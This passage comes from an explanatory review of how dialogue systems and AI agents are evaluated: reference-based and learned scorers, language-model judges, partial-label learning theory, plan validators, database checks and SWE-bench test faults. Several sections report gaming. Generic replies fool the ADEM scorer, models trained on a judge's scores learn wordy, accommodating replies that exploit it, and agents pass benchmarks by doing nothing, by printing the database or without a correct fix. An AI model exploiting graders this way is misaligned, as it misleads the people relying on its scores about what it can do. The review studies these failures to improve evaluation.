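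Adding poorer references made BLEU worse, because BLEU treats every reference as correct, but it made deltaBLEU better. Most of the added references were mediocre rather than bad, and Galley and colleagues found only a small benefit from those with negative weights. They thought bad replies chosen at random might help more. DeltaBLEU still depends on shared words, so a good reply that nobody has recorded gets no credit.

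Zhao and colleagues used several references to measure variety as well as quality. Their program writes $N$ replies $h_i$ to a conversation that has $M$ references $r_j$, and $d$ is the similarity of two replies, from 0 to 1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j d(r_j, h_i), \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i d(r_j, h_i)$$

Precision is high if every reply resembles some reference, and recall is high if every reference resembles some reply. Suppose the references for the emergency call are a question about the time, a question about injuries and a promise of help, and $d$ is 1 when two replies do the same thing and 0 otherwise. A program that asks about the time in three different ways has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. A program that asks about the time, promises help and mentions the weather has a precision and recall of 2/3.

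When $d$ checked only whether two replies had the same function, such as answering or asking, a standard program had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51 on recorded telephone conversations. A program designed to vary the intent of its replies had lower precision (0.70) but higher recall (0.60). These scores depend on extra references that Zhao and colleagues took from similar conversations and filtered with a classifier that was right only 71% of the time.

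An agent takes one action at a time, so it can have a validity rate of 100% but very low recall. Recall is more useful for testing a program that proposes alternatives for a reference list, as the language models did for MobiBench. Low recall against a sample of people's actions would show that the program keeps proposing the same kind of action.

### Scorers that read the conversation

Other researchers trained models to recognise a good reply. Three well-known scorers use different information:

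| Scorer | What it compares the reply with | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| ADEM (2017) | The conversation and a reference | Human ratings |
| RUBER (2017) | The previous message and a reference | Real replies and random ones |
| USR (2020) | The conversation and any facts the reply should use | Conversations without ratings |

ADEM, by Lowe and colleagues, turns the conversation, the reference and the reply into lists of numbers, or vectors, written $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$. Its score is

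$$\text{score} = \frac{c^{T} M \hat r + r^{T} N \hat r - \alpha}{\beta},$$

where training sets the matrices $M$ and $N$ so that the scores come close to human ratings, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the result on a scale from 1 to 5. The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation and the second how well it fits the reference. On 616 test replies, ADEM's correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version without the reference reached 0.37 and one without the conversation 0.35, so the conversation was at least as informative as the reference.

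ADEM did worse on programs it hadn't seen in training. When Lowe and colleagues trained it without any replies from one source and then tested it only on that source's replies, its scores had an average correlation of 0.15 with human ratings. Some of that drop is to be expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality. It still matters, because benchmarks are used to compare new programs.

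*RUBER* (2017) scores replies without needing human ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues took 1.4 million exchanges from a Chinese forum and paired each message with its real reply and with a random one. They trained a network to score the real reply higher by at least a set margin. The final score combines the network's score with the reply's similarity to the reference. On replies retrieved from the forum, the correlation with human ratings was 0.32 for the similarity score, 0.43 for the network's score and 0.49 for their average. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.50.

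That success didn't carry over to other data. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019) tested RUBER on 300 message–reply pairs and found a correlation of 0.06. With better networks, adding the reference part lowered the correlation in every setting. The paper suggests that differences in data or language could explain the contradiction.

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses no references, because no collection could cover all possible replies. It scores qualities such as naturalness and interest separately, then combines the scores. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.48 on another.

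Without a reference, a scorer can't reject a good reply merely for differing from a recorded one. Its standard comes instead from the training data and the qualities chosen for scoring. People weigh those qualities differently. When Mehri and Eskenazi calculated how much each quality affected each annotator's overall rating, one annotator gave most weight to naturalness and another paid more attention to the use of facts. A scorer with fixed weights will favour one of these preferences in every comparison.

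### How to fool a learned scorer

Sai and colleagues gave ADEM Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5, along with altered versions of those replies.

| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

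A program that always answered "fantastic! how are you?" would therefore have outscored the recorded human reply in most conversations. ADEM gave almost everything a score close to 2.75. Lowe and colleagues had noticed this tendency and attributed it to the training method, which penalizes large errors heavily and so favors average scores.

The formula also makes ADEM easy to exploit. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the reply's vector, minus a constant, so moving the vector in one direction always raises the score, whatever the reply says. Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 customer service tweets for the highest-scoring reply to each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93 on ADEM, but people rated a sample of them 1.9 on average.

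Scores that use references can be just as easy to game. Mehri and Eskenazi tested F1, the word-overlap score used above for typed text, on a "reply" made of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in the dataset. This reply scored 25.6, while a trained dialogue model scored 22.0.

### What recorded bad replies revealed

RUBER learned from random wrong replies, which are usually off topic, so a scorer can reject them by checking the topic alone. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called DailyDialog++ to test whether scorers do more than that. The dataset has five good replies for each of about 19,000 conversations and, for about 11,000 of them, five misleading ones. Annotators wrote the misleading replies by reusing words or ideas from the conversation in a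 way that made no sense, and others checked that none was acceptable.

In one conversation, a speaker claims they can do 30 push-ups a minute and calls it "a piece of cake", but the other person doubts it. "Start your timer, here we go." is a good reply to those doubts, while "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" is a misleading one.

The table shows how often each scorer classified replies correctly. Half the replies were good and half were bad, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sai and colleagues trained the DEB scorer on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

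| Scorer | Random bad replies | Misleading bad replies | Misleading, after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| RUBER-Large | 82% | 69% | 87% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% | 93% |

DEB accepted about 88% of the good replies, but also about 11% of the random bad replies and 54% of the misleading ones. The ordinary check against human ratings did not reveal this problem, because DEB had the best correlation of all the scorers tested, at 0.52.

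Such errors can hide large differences between systems. Suppose 80% of one system's replies and 60% of another's are good, and the rest are misleading. With DEB's error rates, the scorer would accept about 81% of the first system's replies and 75% of the second's. The first figure is nearly right because the false rejections and false acceptances almost cancel, but the gap between the systems shrinks from 20 points to less than seven.

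Training on misleading replies from just 100 conversations raised the share of misleading replies that DEB recognised from 46% to 71%. But the scorers may have learned the patterns annotators used to write misleading replies rather than what makes a reply sensible. When RUBER-Large was trained only on misleading replies, it classified 90% correctly in the misleading test but only 64% in the random one. It may have learned to reject replies that repeat words from the conversation, which doesn't help it detect a bad reply about something else. DEB's 93% likewise comes from misleading replies written to the same instructions as those in its training data. A fair test of a scorer must include some kinds of bad reply that were not in its training data.

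### Language models as evaluators

A general language model can score replies without special training if the developer gives it the conversation and a description of what to look for. *MEDAL* (2025), for example, gives the model a list of possible faults, such as contradicting an earlier statement, and has it mark each one that occurs anywhere in the dialogue.

Such models' scores often agree with human ratings much better than ADEM's did. *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of speech systems in conversations with several people, compared two models with human raters on 100 samples. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.73 to 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B, depending on which group of qualities was rated. But the samples came from five systems, so a judge could get a high correlation largely by recognising the better systems, even if it couldn't tell a system's good replies from its bad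 ones.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) measured agreement on 360 dialogues with coding agents, using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for how natural the dialogue sounded but 0.51 for coherence. Even so, the coherence scores ranked 84.3% of system pairs in the same order as people did.

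*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) goes further and calls human and model ratings statistically indistinguishable. The correlations were very high, but the conclusion rests on a test that found no significant difference, and a small study can miss a real difference. *EmplifAI* (2026), by contrast, warns against relying on the model judge alone. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave near-perfect marks to Japanese medical dialogues written by language models. Crowd workers' ratings of 100 dialogues mostly correlated with the judge's, but not for the dialogues written by GPT. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks can't separate good systems from excellent ones, just as ADEM couldn't when it scored nearly everything 2.75.

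The judge's preferences matter most when a model trains on its scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to write wordy, overly accommodating replies that satisfied the judge but didn't sound like people talking. They also gave much lower probabilities to the replies people had written. The wordiness is the clearer sign that the models were exploiting the judge. The lower probabilities alone would be weak evidence, since a model that always picks the same acceptable reply also gives a low probability to all the others.

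Recorded bad replies are still useful for checking such judges. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models into one scorer, used DailyDialog++ for this and had GPT-4 write good and misleading replies for two other datasets. This is much cheaper than paying annotators, but GPT-4 may not produce the kinds of mistakes that a similar judge would miss.

Agent benchmarks could record tempting bad actions in the same way. For the flight request, these might include changing the ticket before checking the fee, or telling the customer the flight was changed when it wasn't. The test also needs unusual good actions, such as cancelling and rebooking at the same price, because a judge that rejected everything would pass a test made only of bad ones. Someone should also check that the bad actions are actually bad, since when Sai and colleagues had people inspect 500 of their random "bad"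 replies, about 5% were not clearly bad.

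## What can be learned when the acceptable set is only partly known?

A benchmark designer rarely knows the whole acceptable set. The records may list several actions of which only some are right, or one right action with no information about the others. Learning theorists have studied when a program can learn correct answers from each kind of record. Many of their results also limit what a grader can conclude from the same records.

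### Several names for one face

Suppose a newspaper photograph of two people is captioned "Ana and Ben". The photograph could help train a face-recognition program, but the caption doesn't indicate which face is whose. Each face therefore comes with a *candidate set*, a set of labels known to contain the one true label. Training on such sets is called *partial-label learning*. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) applied it to television scripts, which list the characters in a scene without matching them to faces. The program misnamed 6% of faces in 16 episodes of *Lost* when it had 8 characters to choose from, and 13% when it had 32.

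Such a program can learn because candidate sets overlap. If a very similar face appears above the caption "Ana and Carla", Ana is the only name that fits both pictures.

One way to use the captions, the *averaging* approach, treats all the candidates alike. Its simplest version assumes that every name in the caption is correct and tries to raise all their scores. Cour and colleagues instead raise only the average score. Let $g_a(x)$ be the program's score for name $a$ on face $x$, let $S$ be the candidate set, and let $\psi$ be a penalty that shrinks as a score rises. The two versions penalise the candidates' scores as follows:

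$$\text{simple: } \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}\psi\big(g_a(x)\big), \qquad \text{average: } \psi\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S} g_a(x)\Big)$$

Both also penalise high scores for names outside the caption. Suppose the program scores Ana at 3 and Ben at −1, and $\psi(u)$ is $\max(0, 1-u)^2$. The average score is 1, so the second penalty is zero and Ana's score can stay above Ben's. The first penalty is 2, entirely because of Ben's low score, so training raises Ben's score even if the face is Ana's.

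The *identification* approach estimates the true label during training. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) describes one such procedure, which starts by giving every name in the caption the same weight. It trains the program on a small batch of pictures, counting each name according to its weight. It then takes the program's new probabilities, sets those for names outside the caption to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. These become the weights for the next round. If the program gives Ana 60%, Ben 20% and Carla 20%, and the caption lists only Ana and Ben, the new weights are 75% for Ana and 25% for Ben. An early mistake can reinforce itself because the program trains on its own predictions.

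### A wrong label that always comes along

Suppose Ben is Ana's bodyguard, and every caption that names one of them also names the other. A program that swaps their names is consistent with every caption, and more captions of the same kind will never reveal the error.

Cour and colleagues measure how close a dataset comes to this situation by its *ambiguity degree*:

$$\gamma = \max_{x,\,y,\,z\neq y} \Pr\big(z \in S \mid x, y\big)$$

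Here $y$ is the true name for face $x$, and $z$ is a wrong one. The ambiguity degree is the highest probability of any single wrong name appearing in the caption. It is 0 if captions never contain extra names, and 1 if some wrong name is certain to accompany a true one.

Call an error visible if the program's answer is not in the caption. Whenever the program names the wrong person, the caption lacks that name with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so

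$$\text{visible error} \le \text{true error} \le \frac{\text{visible error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a visible error of 4%, the true error is at most 5% if $\gamma$ is 0.2, but it could be as high as 40% if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

*Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) proved that an ambiguity degree $\gamma$ below 1 is enough for learning, as long as the set of rules the program can learn includes the correct one and isn't too rich. The guarantee requires more examples than it would with exact labels, at least 2.4 times as many at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 13.5 times as many at $\gamma = 0.9$.

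A program can sometimes learn even when $\gamma$ is 1. If a wrong label always accompanies the true one, but none of the rules the program could learn confuses the two, the extra label does no harm. Liu and Dietterich therefore give a more general condition, which compares the visible and true errors of every rule the program could learn:

$$\eta = \inf_{h:\ \text{true error}(h) > 0} \frac{\text{visible error}(h)}{\text{true error}(h)} > 0$$

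If some rule makes true errors but no visible ones, a learner that only minimises visible errors can't be relied on to reject it.

For captioned photographs, Liu and Dietterich also found a condition that can be checked by counting captions. For any two names, some captions must contain the first without the second. They assume that a face's appearance depends only on whose face it is, not on who else is in the picture. If the rarest of these combinations occurs in a share $\alpha$ of the photographs, and each photograph has $r$ faces, the visible error is at least $\alpha/r$ times the true error. This guarantee can be very weak. With four faces per photograph and an $\alpha$ of 2%, the visible error must fall to 0.01% to guarantee a true error of at most 2%.

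### How the candidate sets arise

Stronger guarantees depend on assumptions about where the extra labels come from. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* assumes that, whatever the picture shows, every set containing the true label is equally likely, except the set of all labels, which never occurs. With ten labels, 511 possible sets contain the true label, and 255 of these also contain any given wrong label, so $\gamma$ is just under one half.

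Under this assumption, the identification approach is *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data it does as well as it would with true labels. But the proof relies on the real probability of each label, which the practical procedure has to replace with the program's own estimates.

The paper also describes a way to collect data that fits the assumption. A computer picks a random set of labels for each picture, a person says whether the true label is in it, and the sets that get a yes go into the dataset. The names in captions aren't random in this way, because people tend to appear with the same colleagues and relatives. The methods worked better on datasets with more varied candidate sets, which fit the assumption more closely. Wu, Lv and Sugiyama later proved a similar result under a weaker assumption that covers many of the earlier settings (*Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, 2021).

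### Choosing a model without true labels

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best one, but with partial labels it isn't obvious which version is best. Most papers on the subject choose by testing each version on a separate set of examples with true labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* that such examples are by definition unavailable in this problem. If a developer did have them, it would often be better to train on them.

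The first of the two substitutes tested is the *covering rate*, the share of cases in which the model's answer is in the candidate set. It exceeds accuracy by at most $\gamma$ times the error rate, so a model with 80% accuracy has a covering rate of at most 90% if $\gamma$ is 0.5.

The covering rate ranks models correctly if all wrong labels are equally likely to appear in the candidate sets. Otherwise it can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose one model names 80% of faces correctly, and its wrong names usually belong to someone else in the same photograph. If 90% of those wrong names are in the caption, its covering rate is 98%. A second model names 90% of faces correctly, but only 10% of its wrong names are in the caption, so its covering rate is 91%.

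The second substitute, *approximated accuracy*, gives no credit for an answer outside the candidate set. An answer inside the set gets credit equal to the model's probability for that answer divided by its total probability for the set. Naming Ana in the earlier example would score 0.75. On average, this credit equals the true accuracy if the model's probabilities are right and the choice of candidates gives no further clue to the true label. An overconfident model would get too much credit.

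To test both on realistic data, Wang and colleagues had ten people label each of 50,000 small pictures and let them tick several labels when unsure. One dataset pools all the labels ticked for each picture. The other uses only the largest set that any one person ticked, which leaves out the true label more often. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen models on new pictures. PRODEN follows the identification steps described above, and ABS-GCE is an averaging method.

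| Candidate sets | Method | Chosen by covering rate | Chosen by approximated accuracy | Chosen with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | PRODEN | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Pooled | ABS-GCE | 74.2% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Largest | PRODEN | 75.0% | 68.5% | 76.9% |
| Largest | ABS-GCE | 75.2% | 72.9% | 76.0% |

The covering rate was almost as useful as true labels, even though people's label choices didn't fit its underlying assumption. Identification was about 12 points better than averaging on the pooled sets but had no advantage on the others, probably because it gives all its weight to labels in the set and so learns a wrong label whenever the true one is missing. A second type of neural network showed the same pattern.

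### One correct answer out of many

When several answers are correct, a demonstration shows the learner only one of them. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which imitates the demonstrator by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. It works well if the demonstrator's behaviour follows one of a limited number of patterns.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the rule for correctness is simple. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions, and predicting which one a particular student will write is much harder than describing what makes a solution correct. Their learner starts with a list of possible rules that includes the true one. It is given demonstrations but no feedback on whether its own answers are right.

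Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose one rule for the flight program accepts only asking about the fee, while another accepts both asking and changing the ticket. The first rule is correct, so the demonstrator always asks. Both rules fit every recorded booking, so a learner can adopt the second and change the next customer's ticket without asking, even though asking would have been safe under either rule. Joshi and colleagues prove this failure with an example of the same form, in which the answers are 0 and 1.

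A learner can do worse if it assumes that the demonstrator chooses evenly among the correct answers. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers, a rival rule accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. That answer has a probability of 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the rival, so every demonstration favours the rival. A learner that follows the rival is right only 10% of the time. These are worst cases, and a real language model would probably keep asking about the fee because it carries habits over from similar prompts.

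A safer method is to choose the answer that most of the remaining rules accept, and to discard any rule that rejects a demonstration. But this method can be slow to learn. Joshi and colleagues show that with 1,000 possible rules, it can make at least 499 mistakes.

Their own method gives each rule a weight, starting at 1, and chooses the answer with the greatest total weight behind it. After each demonstration, it updates the weights:

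| Does the rule accept the demonstration? | Does it accept the learner's answer? | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| no | either | 0 |
| yes | yes | unchanged |
| yes | no | doubled |

The last row is the most important because the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, yet it gives more influence to the rules under which that answer would have been wrong.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the rules that drop to zero carried at least as much weight as the doubling adds. The true rule's weight, meanwhile, doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total $|R|$, the number of rules. Therefore

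$$M \le \log_2 |R|.$$

With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, however long it runs. This guarantee requires the true rule to be on the list and every demonstration to be correct. A softer version of the update allows for imperfect demonstrations but needs more of them. The method must also store a weight for every rule, which is impractical if the rules are all the possible settings of a large neural network.

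Joshi and colleagues stress that doing as well as the demonstrator is a different task from imitating the demonstrator. A match score measures how well a learner imitates. If every answer to every question were correct, a learner could do as well as the demonstrator without seeing any demonstrations, but however many it saw, it could not tell which answer the demonstrator would give to a new question.

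### Full sets, verdicts and demonstrations

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* compares three kinds of feedback. The learner may see the whole set of correct labels, propose a label and be told whether it is correct, or see one correct label that a demonstrator chose. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate, $k$ is the number of possible labels, and $\ell$ is the largest number that can be correct at once. The table's entries leave out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the rules.

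| Feedback | Examples that are enough, if the rules are learnable |
|---|---|
| Full set | about $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Verdict on a proposed label | about $k/\varepsilon$ |
| One demonstrated label | about $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ |

The extra factor $k$ for verdicts arises because the paper's learners propose labels at random, so they test any particular label only once in $k$ attempts.

Some rules that are easy to learn from verdicts can't be learned from demonstrations. The paper's example has three labels, which can stand for asking, changing and rebooking. Under most of the possible rules, asking is always correct, and so is one of the other two, depending on the booking. Under one exceptional rule, asking is never correct and the other two always are. The full set of correct actions for one booking, or a single verdict on asking, is enough to tell which kind of rule applies. The program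 can then choose one action that is correct for every booking, such as asking under the usual rules or changing under the exceptional one. But if the demonstrator never asks, the demonstrations look the same under both kinds of rule.

The paper proves that no learner can succeed here, and the example gives a rough estimate of how often a learner must fail. Suppose that under the usual rules, changing and rebooking are each correct for a random half of the bookings. On a new booking, a program that asks with probability $p$ is right with probability $(1+p)/2$ under a usual rule and $1-p$ under the exceptional one. The best guarantee, however many demonstrations the program sees, comes from setting $p$ to one third, which makes it right two thirds of the time in both cases.

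A learner that sees only demonstrations can't tell which of the remaining rules is true, so it needs answers that satisfy several rules at once. The paper therefore combines rules in groups, so that each combined rule accepts only what every rule in its group accepts. The general result is that the original rules are learnable from demonstrations exactly when the combined rules are learnable from full sets. In the example, combining a usual rule with the exceptional one leaves either changing or rebooking as the only acceptable action for each booking, and which one remains varies between bookings with no pattern to learn.

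Groups of $\ell+1$ rules are enough to show a conflict. If the sets of correct labels have no label in common, then each label in any chosen set is missing from some other set. The chosen set has at most $\ell$ labels, so it and at most $\ell$ other sets already have no label in common.

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, the learner may need very many. If up to three labels can be correct, halving the target error roughly doubles the number of full sets needed but can multiply the number of demonstrations by eight. In the paper's hardest cases, each label is wrong for a small share of inputs, about $1/n$, and the demonstrations never show which inputs those are. The learner can't reduce its error much below $1/n$ until it has seen a large share of all $n^\ell$ inputs.

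Joshi and colleagues need only about $1/\varepsilon$ correct demonstrations, no matter how many answers are acceptable, but they assume a finite list of rules. The hardest cases have infinitely many rules, so their result is consistent with this one. Which result is more relevant to a real task depends on how much a designer can say in advance about what makes an action acceptable.

### Giving more than one answer

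Learning is easier when the learner can return several answers and only the best one counts, a scoring method called pass@k. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, studied this for demonstrators who make mistakes, with one demonstration per question. A learner that gives one answer can need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance, while one that gives two or more needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

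They explain the difference with a question that has two possible answers, only one of which is right. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that must give one answer has to detect this small preference, and if it follows the majority, it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be right with 95% probability. A learner that can give two answers returns both and needs no demonstrations.

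Allowing more than two answers helps further if one fixed rule determines what is correct, but this gain can disappear if the learner has to match the demonstrator under every possible rule at once.

Whether an agent benefits from a second attempt depends on who makes the final choice. A program that suggests two replies to a human operator can benefit, because the operator picks between them, but one that changes tickets by itself has to commit to one action. Scoring that program on the better of two attempts would give it credit for choosing between them, which it didn't do.

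### From training to grading

All these results are about training, so applying them to the grading of agents is an inference. The easiest to carry over is the covering rate. Suppose a grader accepts every action on a list that may contain mistakes, such as a language model's unchecked suggestions. Let $P$ be the share of the agent's actions that pass, and suppose that any given unacceptable action has a probability of at most $\gamma$ of being on the list. The passes then consist of acceptable actions and at most a share $\gamma$ of the unacceptable ones, so

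$$\mathrm{Valid}(\pi) \ge \frac{P-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

A pass rate of 90% guarantees a validity rate of at least about 86% if $\gamma$ is 0.3, but guarantees nothing if $\gamma$ is 0.9. The bound holds even if the list omits some acceptable actions. The risk of a high $\gamma$ is greatest when the same model writes the list and runs the agent, because the list is then likely to include the agent's most common mistakes. MobiBench's annotators reduced $\gamma$ by removing wrong suggestions.

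The bodyguard problem also has a counterpart in tool calls. The any-order rule gives the same score to an agent that always checks the fee before changing the ticket and one that always checks it too late, however many test cases the benchmark has. A designer can look for such pairs by counting, as with captions. If two kinds of action appear on exactly the same lists, the benchmark can't distinguish them, and somebody should check whether both are acceptable.

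When each state has one correct demonstration, the errors are false rejections instead, and the records don't show how many there are. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* points out that any set of demonstrations could have come from cases where each recorded answer was the only correct one. For example, if staff changed the ticket for some customers and asked about the fee for others, the records can't show whether both actions were acceptable for every customer or only one was correct for each.

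Verdicts can separate these cases because, unlike demonstrations, they can establish that an action is wrong. But they are a poor way to find a first acceptable action. On a screen with 37 possible actions, three of them acceptable, a random proposal would fail more than nine times in ten, whereas a person can demonstrate one that works. It therefore makes sense to record a demonstration for each state and save the verdicts for actions that don't match it.

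A designer who only wants the overall validity rate may need only a small number of verdicts. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 600 of 1,000 steps, and a reviewer judges a random 100 of the other 400 actions and finds 70 acceptable. The estimated validity rate is $60\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 88\%$, with a standard error of just under two percentage points. Listing every acceptable action for all 1,000 steps would take far more work.

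That estimate, like the theory, assumes all the references and verdicts are correct. If a model replaced the reviewer and also accepted a fifth of the unacceptable actions, the estimate would rise to about 90.4%. Like the dialogue scorer DEB, such a judge would make the gap between good and bad agents look smaller than it is.

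## When can the result be checked instead of the action?

Human reviewers are expensive, so most agent benchmarks use a program to do the scoring. A program can often check whether a result is good, but it can rarely do the same for a single action. An *outcome check* therefore examines what the agent leaves behind, such as a database or a piece of code, and ignores the steps in between. It accepts any result that satisfies a rule, so nobody has to list the acceptable actions in advance. For example, an agent that cancels and rebooks passes if it ends up with the right ticket, even if nobody anticipated that route. AndroidWorld uses outcome checks, and in MobiBench's comparison their success rate was within two percentage points of the human evaluators' figure.

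### Checking a plan

In automated planning, a program finds a sequence of steps from a starting situation to a goal. A problem can have endless correct plans, so comparing a plan with a recorded one makes little sense. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a tool of the same name that simulates the plan instead. The tool checked several thousand plans for an international competition, and *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses it to check plans from language models.

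VAL needs a description of every action: what must be true beforehand (its precondition), which facts it removes and which it adds. If $s_{i-1}$ is the set of facts before action $a_i$, the facts afterwards are

$$s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \mathrm{removed}(a_i)\big) \cup \mathrm{added}(a_i).$$

A plan is valid if every precondition holds when its action's turn comes and the goal holds at the end. For a customer who wants to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday, the description might look like this:

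| Action | Precondition | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fee | none | nothing | fee known |
| Change ticket | fee known, Monday ticket | Monday ticket | Tuesday ticket |
| Cancel | Monday ticket | Monday ticket | credit |
| Rebook | credit | credit | Tuesday ticket |
| Buy second ticket | none | nothing | Tuesday ticket |

The goal is to have a Tuesday ticket and no Monday ticket. A validator accepts either checking the fee and then changing the ticket, or cancelling and rebooking. It rejects changing the ticket before checking the fee, because the fee check is a precondition for the change. It also rejects buying a second ticket and stopping there, because the Monday ticket remains. None of ADK's three rules for comparing tool calls gets all four cases right.

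But the validator would also accept the result if the agent checked the fee, bought a second ticket and then changed the first one, leaving the customer with two tickets for Tuesday. It would miss the extra ticket because the description it works from records only whether there is a Tuesday ticket, not how many.

The program can also have faults. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that VAL accepted some wrong plans and crashed on some correct ones. Abdulaziz and Lammich built a new validator and used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that it follows a definition of a valid plan. That definition is 50 lines long, while the corresponding part of VAL takes 224. The proof rules out mistakes in the checking, but a proven validator would still accept the two Tuesday tickets.

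### Comparing databases

Few agent benchmarks describe every action so precisely. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, let the agent work on a simulated company's database and compare only the end result with an annotated one. The reward for an attempt is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain pieces of text. Each factor is otherwise 0.

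In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in the conversation. It can look up anything and word its messages freely.

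Both factors can let bad attempts through. The first let the do-nothing agent pass 38% of the airline tasks. For the text check, Zhu and colleagues found that another 2% of these tasks only require text that appears word for word in the database, so an agent can pass them by printing the whole database.

Comparing final databases rejects good attempts when more than one final database is acceptable. Refusing a change and rebooking the flight produce different databases, and the check accepts only one. If Anthropic is right that Claude Opus 4.5's loophole gave the customer a better solution, τ²-bench wrongly failed it. The original τ-bench illustrates its airline tasks with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy ticket and proposes cancelling and rebooking, one of the moves that τ²-bench later marked as failures. The bookings may differ enough to justify both verdicts, but the example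 shows that two careful designers could easily write different answer keys.

### Running tests on code

Code has even more acceptable versions than a database, but it can be checked by running it. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported fault in a real software project, asks for a fix, and then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

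The tests come from the project's own developers, who wrote them to check one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of the problems that remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found 59.4% of them faulty:

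| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix fails if it names the function something else. In another, the original developers fixed three faults together. The agent gets a description of only one, but the tests check all three.

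The 59.4% applies only to the hardest problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But some models passed problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in its written reasoning for one, it recalled the release notes that introduced a parameter the tests required. The faulty tests therefore favoured models that had seen the original fixes in training, so the errors were unlikely to affect all models equally.

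OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that are too strict but was likely to miss tests that are too weak. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct fix. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 broken, while a review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. This audit also looked for weak tests. The engineers identified them as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted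 review.

Models can still pass broken tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be correct solutions, and others may be incomplete fixes that passed only because the tests were weak, but it's impossible to tell which from the pass rate alone.

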